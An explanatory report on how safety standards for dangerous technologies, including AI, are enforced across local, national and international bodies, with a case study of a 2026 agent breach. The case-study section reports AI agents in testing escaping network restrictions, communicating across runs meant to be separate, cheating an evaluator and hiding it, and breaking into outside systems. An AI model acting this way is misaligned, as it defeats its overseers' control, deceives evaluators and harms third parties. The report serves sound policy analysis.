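# Enforcing safety standards on dangerous technologies across local, national and international agencies

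## What enforcing a safety standard across borders involves

A safety standard is a requirement for how people build, test, store or use a dangerous technology. It may cover the technology itself, such as how well an aircraft seat must resist fire, or the people who work with it, such as how long a pilot may fly without rest. Governments, international organisations, industry associations and companies write such standards for nuclear material, toxic chemicals, aircraft and, more recently, advanced AI. These technologies cross borders, as does the damage when they fail, but the power to fine a company, withdraw its licence or close its plant mostly stops at the border because it rests on national, state or city law. Several agencies therefore nearly always have to share the work of enforcing a standard across borders.

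Some safety standards are binding, meaning that an authority can compel a company or government to meet them. Others are voluntary, and a company chooses whether to follow them, perhaps under pressure from customers or insurers. The wording of a standard often doesn't show which kind it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for nuclear matters, publishes detailed safety standards for reactors, which its member states are mostly free to adopt or ignore. It also runs safeguards, which bind any state that has signed a safeguards agreement. Under these, the agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A voluntary standard can also become binding through national law. For example, if a parliament copies the IAEA's reactor standards into law, every reactor operator in that country has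 to comply with them.

Enforcement also differs from coordination in that at least one authority can impose a consequence on someone who would rather not comply. Coordination includes exchanging incident reports, agreeing on definitions and running tests together. There is a good deal of coordination on AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". According to UN India's *AI explained*, which summarises the panel's findings, more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines exist, but they are fragmented and inconsistent, and people have rarely tested whether they work.

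### Five steps from rule to penalty

Enforcement has five steps: setting the rule, adopting it in national law, supervising those it applies to, checking compliance and penalising breaches. Civil aviation is a convenient example because its arrangements date from the Chicago Convention of 1944 and cover nearly every country.

The rule often comes from a treaty body, an international organisation that states create under a treaty to administer it or check that members comply. In aviation this is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council adopts standards on subjects ranging from pilot licensing to accident investigation. In other fields, a regional body such as the European Union sets the rule first, one country legislates and others copy it, or a private standards organisation drafts a text that governments later adopt.

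Legislatures and ministries are responsible for adopting international standards into national law. ICAO's standards are addressed to states, and an airline has to follow them only because its own government has written them into domestic rules. A government that finds a standard impracticable may notify ICAO that its practice differs, so part of the standard can be lost at this stage. EU regulations don't need this step because they apply directly in every member state. In federal countries, the central government may displace state or local law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, or it may let states set stricter rules.

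Day-to-day supervision is the job of a national regulator, a public authority with legal power to supervise and penalise within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies American airlines and then continues to monitor them. States and cities do much of the supervision of chemicals, and a city fire department may well decide how much of an explosive fertiliser a warehouse can hold. National regulators save effort through mutual recognition agreements, under which one authority accepts another's approvals or test results. Under the Chicago Convention, for instance, a country normally accepts the airworthiness certificates that other countries issue for aircraft on their own registers. Governments also use export controls to try to regulate what leaves their territory. These national rules require a licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to foreigners.

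Checking compliance involves more kinds of organisation than any other part of enforcement. In treaties it is usually called verification, which means gathering evidence, independent of a party's own word, on whether that party complies. IAEA inspectors check nuclear sites and national inspectors check factories. Private auditors also check compliance, including by surveying much of the world's merchant fleet on behalf of the countries that register the ships. A check made before a product goes on sale is called conformity assessment, and the maker may be allowed to carry it out alone. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) but usually cannot penalise anyone.

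Far fewer bodies can take the last step, penalising a company. National regulators, prosecutors and courts can do so, as can states and cities within their own laws, but most international bodies cannot. A treaty binds the states that join it, not companies, so the treaty body has no direct legal authority over a company and cannot collect a fine from it. It has to put pressure on the government instead. The IAEA's board, for example, can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement, but it cannot fine the firm that runs the reactor.

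Some international bodies can penalize companies directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies because the member states gave it that power. The International Seabed Authority, the treaty body for deep-sea mining, can impose monetary penalties on a mining company because the company signs a contract with it. International law therefore does not rule out a body that fines AI developers, but states would have to agree to create a direct legal tie between that body and the companies, which they have rarely done.

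### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused harm, and many authorities had some claim to act. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps, on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

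The known damage was modest. Scientific American reported that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

Press accounts usually give the scale as about 1,200 agents, some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported that these figures come from a review by METR and Redwood Research, two private research organisations. The UN panel lists METR's investigation among its sources, but neither its summary of the brief nor its press release gives the counts, so METR and Redwood are the right source to cite for them.

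The most obvious rule to apply to this breach is the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. It requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The law does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out. A larger doubt is whether the Act's main duties cover an unreleased model under internal test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this may put such a model outside those duties. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers this breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI did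 disclose it to the AI Office. For a fine under the Act to stand, a court would have to reject the argument that the Act's main duties do not cover unreleased models.

The United States had no AI treaty to adopt, and state officials used general law. Alabama's attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Such laws have the advantage of already existing, but they contain no standard for isolating an AI agent during a test, so a state has to argue that poor isolation amounts to deceiving or endangering the public.

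OpenAI alone seems to have been responsible for supervision at the time of the tests. Hugging Face, the victim, raised the first alarm, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own anomaly detection. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face shut out the last agents on 13 July, and OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July. The AI Office could not yet have used its new powers to step in. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office gained them on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

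Many bodies looked into the incident after that. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026) reported on 4 August in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. METR and Redwood published their review later that month. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office wrote to both companies because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic's own model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, and California opened an investigation. At the end of the month, the press reported a probe by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection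 and competition agency. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions it alongside a new self-regulatory framework from the White House.

International bodies took part in the ways their mandates allow. The OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, logged the breach in its incident monitor. The AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), mentions FBI involvement and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.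 The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but makes no recommendations.

By the end of September no government had penalised OpenAI for the breach. This is probably due in good part to timing, since OpenAI had announced the incident on 21 July and ten weeks is short for any contested legal case. Divided authority also slowed enforcement. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models, but its enforcement powers were new and the reach of its rule was in dispute. State attorneys general had wide powers to investigate, but they generally have to persuade a court to impose a penalty, and the company held most of the evidence. Criminal law is also hard to apply. Huxiu observes that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a string of crimes, but hacking offences usually depend on human intent, and no human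 had chosen the steps. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on repairs and did not publicly seek to hold it liable.

A lawsuit asked a judge to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI called the suit meritless. California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, and Delaware then served its own. The Delaware Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

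On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company a public nuisance and asked the court to order changes in its practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The state also alleges that, during its investigation, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). No court has yet tested the state's claims, and no fine appears to have followed by early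 December.

### Who writes the rule, who checks it, who can punish

People who call for international enforcement of AI safety may want an international body to write the rules, to check whether companies and governments follow them, or to punish those that don't. One organisation rarely does all three. In aviation, ICAO writes the standards, and national authorities inspect airlines and punish those that break them. With nuclear safeguards, states accepted the obligations by treaty, the IAEA checks whether they comply, and the Security Council and individual governments are responsible for any punishment.

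In the Hugging Face case, the EU had written the most relevant rule, and two private research groups did the most detailed public checking. An American state has gone further towards a penalty than any other authority, using law that was not written for AI.

Confusing the three also leads to misplaced criticism. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model and sidelined the proven tool of corporate liability. They have a point about emphasis, though the panel did say that OpenAI's immediate lesson was about neglected basic security. But a scientific panel cannot hold anyone liable. It can only supply evidence to those who can, and this one worked from company disclosures and other people's investigations. Even California, which can ask a court to impose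 penalties, says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

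## Why enforcement by one government may not be enough

California could sue OpenAI partly because the company has its headquarters there. A developer on another continent, with no office or customers in the state, could probably have ignored the state's lawyers. The argument for enforcing AI safety standards jointly has four premises: the harm crosses borders; companies can move the activity or supply it from abroad; a country that adopts strict rules alone puts itself at a disadvantage; and no single country can enforce its rules against every developer. Each premise is true of only some dangerous technologies.

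### Testing the premises

Whether harm crosses a border depends partly on where the border runs. Overfishing by foreign fleets was an international problem for Iceland until it gradually extended its claim over nearby waters from three miles to 200 by 1975. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains that Iceland could then keep foreign boats out and manage the stock better. Countries around a shared sea gain little from such claims, because fish and pollution move between their waters. A chemical warehouse is like Iceland's fishery after the extension, since most of the people an explosion would hurt live under the government that licenses the warehouse. An AI agent with internet access is more like the shared sea, because if it can break into a company's servers from the next city, it can usually do so from another continent.

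Companies move abroad to escape regulation less often than critics of globalisation expected. In *Exporting Standards*, the legal scholar Bradford (2014) notes that few businesses moved to countries with lax pollution rules, and distinguishes consumers, who stay where they are, from capital, which may move. Neither a toy maker nor an AI developer can move its European customers elsewhere, but the AI developer can train and test its model in another country's data centre and serve the same customers over the internet. It can also delay releasing the model in Europe. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) reports that privacy law has delayed the arrival of language models there.

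Climate policy shows why it is hard for one government to act alone. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make it. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), none did, because each would have paid for its own cuts and received little of the benefit. Some AI safety rules differ because they benefit the developer that follows them. Isolating an agent during a test protects the developer's own systems, and OpenAI's agents compromised OpenAI's systems as well as others'. A rule that delays a model's release by several months is closer to the climate case, because rivals abroad can use the time to catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments that all say they support responsible AI but delay or weaken concrete limits because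 they believe they are in a race.

The European Commission may have the longest reach of any AI regulator. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In September a spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases, Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the AI Act may also apply to unreleased models, though this is disputed. But if a developer outside Europe lets anyone download its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, a recall would not retrieve the copies. And the Commission could collect a fine only if that developer had money or business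 within its reach.

### When obeying is cheaper than cheating

A company that cares only about money does better by obeying a rule when the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by the penalty (*F*) is greater than what it would save by cheating (*S*), or *p* × *F* > *S*.

An imaginary developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could save €60 million by skipping the isolation and outside testing that a rule requires. Its maximum fine in the EU, at 3% of turnover, would be €300 million. The expected penalty would exceed the savings only if the regulator had more than a 20% chance of catching the breach and imposing the full fine. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty would be €30 million, and the company would do better financially to break the rule.

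Suppose the developer moves its testing to a second country where fines are as low as South Korea's. The Korean AI Basic Act caps fines at ₩30 million, about €21,000, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, though Korean officials can also order a company to fix its system. Because the logs and staff are now abroad, the EU's chance of catching a breach falls from 30% to 10%. The second country has a 30% chance of catching it, which adds about €6,000 to the expected penalty.

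| Where testing happens | EU's chance of catching a breach | Expected penalty | Saving from cheating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | 30% | €90 million | €60 million | Obey |
| In the second country, which shares nothing | 10% | €30 million | €60 million | Cheat |
| In the second country, which shares its evidence | 30% | €90 million | €60 million | Obey |

The second country can repair the damage just by letting the evidence reach the first, without raising its fines. That is politically much easier than agreeing on a common penalty.

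A regulator with a valuable market can also restore deterrence alone. If it could both fine the developer and shut it out of business worth €400 million in profit, even a 10% chance of detection would bring the expected loss to €70 million, more than the €60 million saved by breaking the rules. Fines based on turnover are weaker against a well-funded laboratory that sells little. Such a laboratory would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which is less than the €60 million saving even if detection were certain. The calculation also assumes that the company weighed the odds, so it is a poor guide to careless breaches.

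### Why governments are tempted to relax

Governments face a similar choice about whether to enforce at all. Suppose that a country that enforces loses 3 units, through lost investment and slower development, and makes each of the two countries 2 units safer. If both enforce, each gains 4 units of safety and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. The table gives country A's result first and country B's second.

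| | B enforces | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A relaxes** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both countries prefer that both enforce than that neither does. But if B enforces, A gets 2 by relaxing and only 1 by enforcing, and if B relaxes, A gets 0 by relaxing and loses 1 by enforcing. Whatever B does, A does better by relaxing. The same is true for B, so both relax and get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

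This result depends on the numbers. If a country's own enforcement gave it 4 units of safety instead of 2, each country would gain by enforcing even if the other did not, and neither would need a treaty. Much of the disagreement about an AI race is about which numbers are right. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out conditions under which every country accelerates even though all would prefer joint restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

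*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models development as a game between two firms, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm sets its speed at every moment, from a full pause to racing at full speed. When the firms show restraint, the one that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance past what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, however, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level at the edge of what is known to be safe will not both keep holding back. So a government whose companies are well ahead can impose strict rules for a while without any agreement, provided it takes the danger seriously.

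Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can threaten to relax its standards if another does. Barrett points out that such threats work better between two countries than among three or more. In a larger group, the members can renegotiate after a breach instead of carrying out a punishment that would hurt them too, so full cooperation may be impossible to sustain.

### Do states need punishing?

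Most governments seem to keep most of their treaty promises, although treaties rarely specify punishments. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, concede that nobody can measure the overall rate, but they consider deliberate violation uncommon. Officials follow rules by habit, governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and most feel some obligation to keep their word. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes first consider whether the wording was unclear, the state lacked the capacity to comply, or the social and economic changes needed more time. The remedies for these problems are clearer rules, money, technical help and openness. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

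One of their examples supports the opposite view almost as well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required certain radars to be "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. It was debatable whether these complied, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty's wording was vague, but some observers thought the lack of a response had encouraged the Soviet Union to go further.

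In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this doesn't show punishment is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when the orchestra has switched to easier music. Similarly, states tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and his co-authors call how much more a treaty requires the depth of cooperation.

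In one model of trade agreements, two countries start with 100% tariffs and agree to cut them. If either country breaks the agreement, the other suspends it temporarily. To sustain a 5% cut, they need to threaten only two periods of suspension, because a country gains little by cheating on so small a cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

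The historical record mostly fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that treaties demanding large changes need a way to punish violations. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty of 1979, left room for the two sides' weapons to grow by 50–70%, so complying was easy. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and Japan and Italy cheated by each building a cruiser 20% larger than announced. The later treaties that cut nuclear arsenals and conventional forces in Europe are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, since they required large cuts but had no provisions for punishment. They answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway, which may be right but is difficult to test.

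More recent evidence leans towards penalties. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that a review of the research found treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results, except in trade and finance, and that enforcement mechanisms could improve some of the others. For AI, the two explanations probably apply to different governments. A country with no staff able to evaluate a model needs help, which a fine would not provide. A country that hosts a leading developer usually has the skills, or can hire them, and is more likely to relax enforcement because it is expensive.

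### Asking for more, or asking more countries

A state can avoid a treaty's penalties by never joining, or by giving notice and leaving. Barrett argues that the debate over compliance has therefore missed half the problem, which is getting states to join and stay. The most a member can gain by cheating is the freedom to act as it would outside the treaty, so a threat strong enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. Such threats are hard to make believable, because punishing a country usually hurts the countries that do the punishing, and treaties that require more of their members need harsher punishments.

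Negotiators therefore tend to have to choose between "broad but shallow" and "narrow but deep" treaties. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and complied perfectly, but the convention did not require them to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts from some countries, but the United States refused to join. Canada and Japan then demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify, which secured their participation but made the cuts smaller. By 2005, Canada was about 30% over its target. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals partly avoided this tradeoff by threatening to restrict trade with countries that did not join.

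Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between how many countries join a treaty and how much it requires of them depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different levels of commitment, a treaty can add reluctant countries without weakening what it requires of the rest. For example, an AI agreement could require every member to report incidents and share evidence, but require outside testing only from countries that host frontier developers.

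### The case for one government, or a few

Bradford's work is the main reason to doubt that a treaty is necessary. She uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through markets without anyone else's agreement. The effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, a willingness to set strict rules, and rules that apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to follow one rule everywhere than to make different versions of their products. Companies that have adopted the EU rule may then lobby their own governments to impose it on local competitors.

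AI meets some of these conditions. A developer normally trains one large model for all its markets, so it can't easily follow a rule about training only in Europe. But filters and product features are easy to vary by country, and *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* in The Brussels Times reports that some American firms have already made Europe-specific versions of their services. Something like the lobbying Bradford describes may also be starting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier.

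The figures that supporters quote are weaker evidence of the EU AI Act's influence abroad than they seem. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that 47% of those citing the Act have headquarters outside the EU. But only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. That leaves fewer than 100 foreign companies citing it, about 3% of the total. Many of them sell in Europe, where the law may bind them anyway. CEPA found that few governments have copied the Act. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks the Brussels Effect is weaker for AI than it was for online shopping and social media, because many countries now want their own models and AI companies.

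Another objection is that the leading developers are so concentrated in the United States and China that these two governments could do most of the enforcing. Unlike the EU, they also have direct authority over the places where most frontier training happens. Barrett's point about small numbers suggests that two countries would find it easier to keep a bargain than 190. This is a good argument against waiting for a universal treaty, but the two rivals would still have to coordinate, and they disagree even about whether the UN should have a role. Development may also become less concentrated. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers, Huxiu reports, and though most are probably not at the frontier now, some could reach today's frontier later.

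Differences between national rules can also be useful. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* contrasts exporting a single rule with having regulators learn from one another's attempts. The EU requires costly assessments of some AI systems before they go on sale, while Britain and Japan let companies release first and monitor afterwards. A few years of comparable incident records could show which approach prevents more harm for the money. Such experiments make sense when failures are local and reversible, but are much harder to justify if one country's failed experiment could seriously harm the others.

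A rule that everyone obeys can still be wrong. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that EU-style digital rules raise costs in poorer countries and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. To reduce this risk, many treaties put technical limits in an annex that members can change by vote, but the whaling commission could already revise its quotas and still set them too high.

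## Dividing enforcement between central and local authorities

Enforcement within the European Union and the United States poses a smaller version of the problem that independent countries face. A company can base itself in whichever state it prefers and sell in all of them, and some states have far more money and expertise for supervision than others. Unlike independent countries, these states have a central authority that may be able to overrule a lax state, pay for its inspectors or supervise companies itself. How well this works depends on who sets the minimum standard, who investigates, who pays, and who can take over if the local authority fails. The EU's AI Act, American law on AI and a US programme for licensing radioactive materials differ on all four.

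### The AI Act: models in Brussels, products in the capitals

The AI Act sets one standard for the whole EU, and member states mostly cannot add stricter requirements in the areas it covers. The Act splits enforcement by technology. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already orders unsafe toys and appliances off the market, supervise most of the products that companies build with AI.

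The AI Office would normally use its new powers over general-purpose models in stages. It first asks a provider for documents. If these don't settle the matter, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the office can demand access to the model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then require the provider to correct the problem. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists these powers and a fine of up to 3% of turnover. A company risks the same maximum fine for withholding documents or refusing access as for breaking the safety rules. California cannot threaten such a fine in its dispute with OpenAI over what the company handed over, and has to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas.

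The office also relies on tips. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may be the most useful source, because they test the model daily and have a commercial reason to complain. By early December the office had sent requests for information but had apparently not fined anyone.

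National authorities will mainly supervise "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Suppose a Spanish firm sells hiring software across Europe, and the Polish authority finds that it breaks the rules. Poland can order the firm to fix the software and, if it doesn't, ban it from the Polish market. Poland must then inform the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the others have to restrict the software too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides who is right. One strict authority can therefore protect the whole market, even if the one in the company's home country does nothing.

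The largest fines that national authorities can impose exceed the Commission's. They reach 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, such as social scoring, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a police force or welfare office that misuses AI may only be ordered to stop in one country but also be fined in another.

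A national authority often can't judge a product without information about the underlying AI model, which may belong to a company in California. It can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on what it can obtain. But if Spain, for example, has too few inspectors to examine hiring software, the Commission cannot send its own. It can take Spain to the EU's Court of Justice, but such cases usually last years and end with a penalty on the state, and the software company keeps selling its product in the meantime.

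The weakness showed early, when many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Germany was among them, because its implementing law was still a draft. The bans on certain practices already applied by then, so in some countries it was unclear who would fine a company that broke them. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, which gives the latecomers more time. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI embedded in products such as machinery. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. National authorities will therefore have no record of enforcing most of their share of the rules for at least another year.

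The European Commission's AI Office, the central half of this arrangement, has few staff. In a reply to the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). This safety unit shares the work on models with a unit for regulation and compliance, and together they employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers, so the two units have a little over two people per provider, and those people also have other duties.

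More staff are coming to the EU AI Office, though probably not quickly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people. Politis says about 40 posts should open across the two units during 2027, which may be the same expansion. The office has struggled to recruit before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the problem when the office had about 125 staff and well over 100 responsibilities, but noted that the safety unit had attracted some leading researchers.

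Taxpayers pay for all of this, through the EU budget for the AI Office and national budgets for the rest. The EU could have charged the companies instead. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the largest platforms pay a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of worldwide net income towards the cost of supervising them. A similar fee would raise little from AI developers that make losses, so it would probably have to be based on turnover or spending on computing.

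### What the GDPR's lead authorities got wrong

The EU had tried a more decentralised arrangement with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. A company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with one "lead authority", the regulator in the country of its main European establishment, instead of answering to 27 regulators on the same question. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for much of the world's technology industry.

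The other regulators can't easily start a case, but they can influence one. The lead authority investigates and sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

These votes have led to much larger fines in some cases. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about what it did with their data. After the board stepped in, Ireland fined the company €225 million in 2021. In a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, Ireland's draft decision contained no fine. Four other authorities objected, the board ordered a fine, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

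But the board can correct a decision only after it has been made. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 164 major cross-border cases that had gone to Ireland by 2021 and found 98% of them unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed the figure. Critics blamed either a shortage of staff or a reluctance to upset companies that provide much of Ireland's tax revenue. It is hard to tell which, since both would slow cases down. Ireland has since imposed more in GDPR fines than any other country, which counts against the simplest claim, that it was unwilling to penalise these companies. But it has collected only a small part of the fines because the companies appeal.

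In an emergency, an authority other than the lead can act on its own territory, though normally for no more than three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so authorities can act more freely against it. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, when OpenAI had no EU establishment, and lifted the block after OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check. OpenAI later set up in Ireland, and the Irish authority became its lead.

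In 2025 the EU agreed on deadlines for cross-border privacy investigations, generally 12 to 15 months with extensions for complex cases. The deadlines address delay but leave the host country in charge. For general-purpose AI models, the EU went further and took the host country out of the process. The AI Office supervises developers wherever they settle, so they gain nothing from choosing a lenient member state.

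Centralising enforcement also has disadvantages. If the Irish regulator was slow, 26 others could object to its drafts and embarrass it. Under the AI Act, no national authority can open its own case against a model provider if the AI Office decides not to. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so a US government that dislikes a fine on an American company can threaten tariffs in return. This makes the Commission more exposed to US pressure than the Irish regulator was, although the Irish regulator may have been too close to the companies.

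### What American states require

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the states have written most of the binding rules on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters for cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents were under test.

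New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The table compares both laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The federal column follows the July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

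| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Not passed |
| Who receives incident reports | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New under secretary in the Commerce Department, and states that opt in |
| Who can seek penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
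| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. The imaginary developer in the previous section saved €60 million by skipping safety work, so a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. With a daily fine of $1 million and a 30% chance of detection, the breach would have to last about 200 days before the expected penalty matched the saving (treating dollars and euros as equal).

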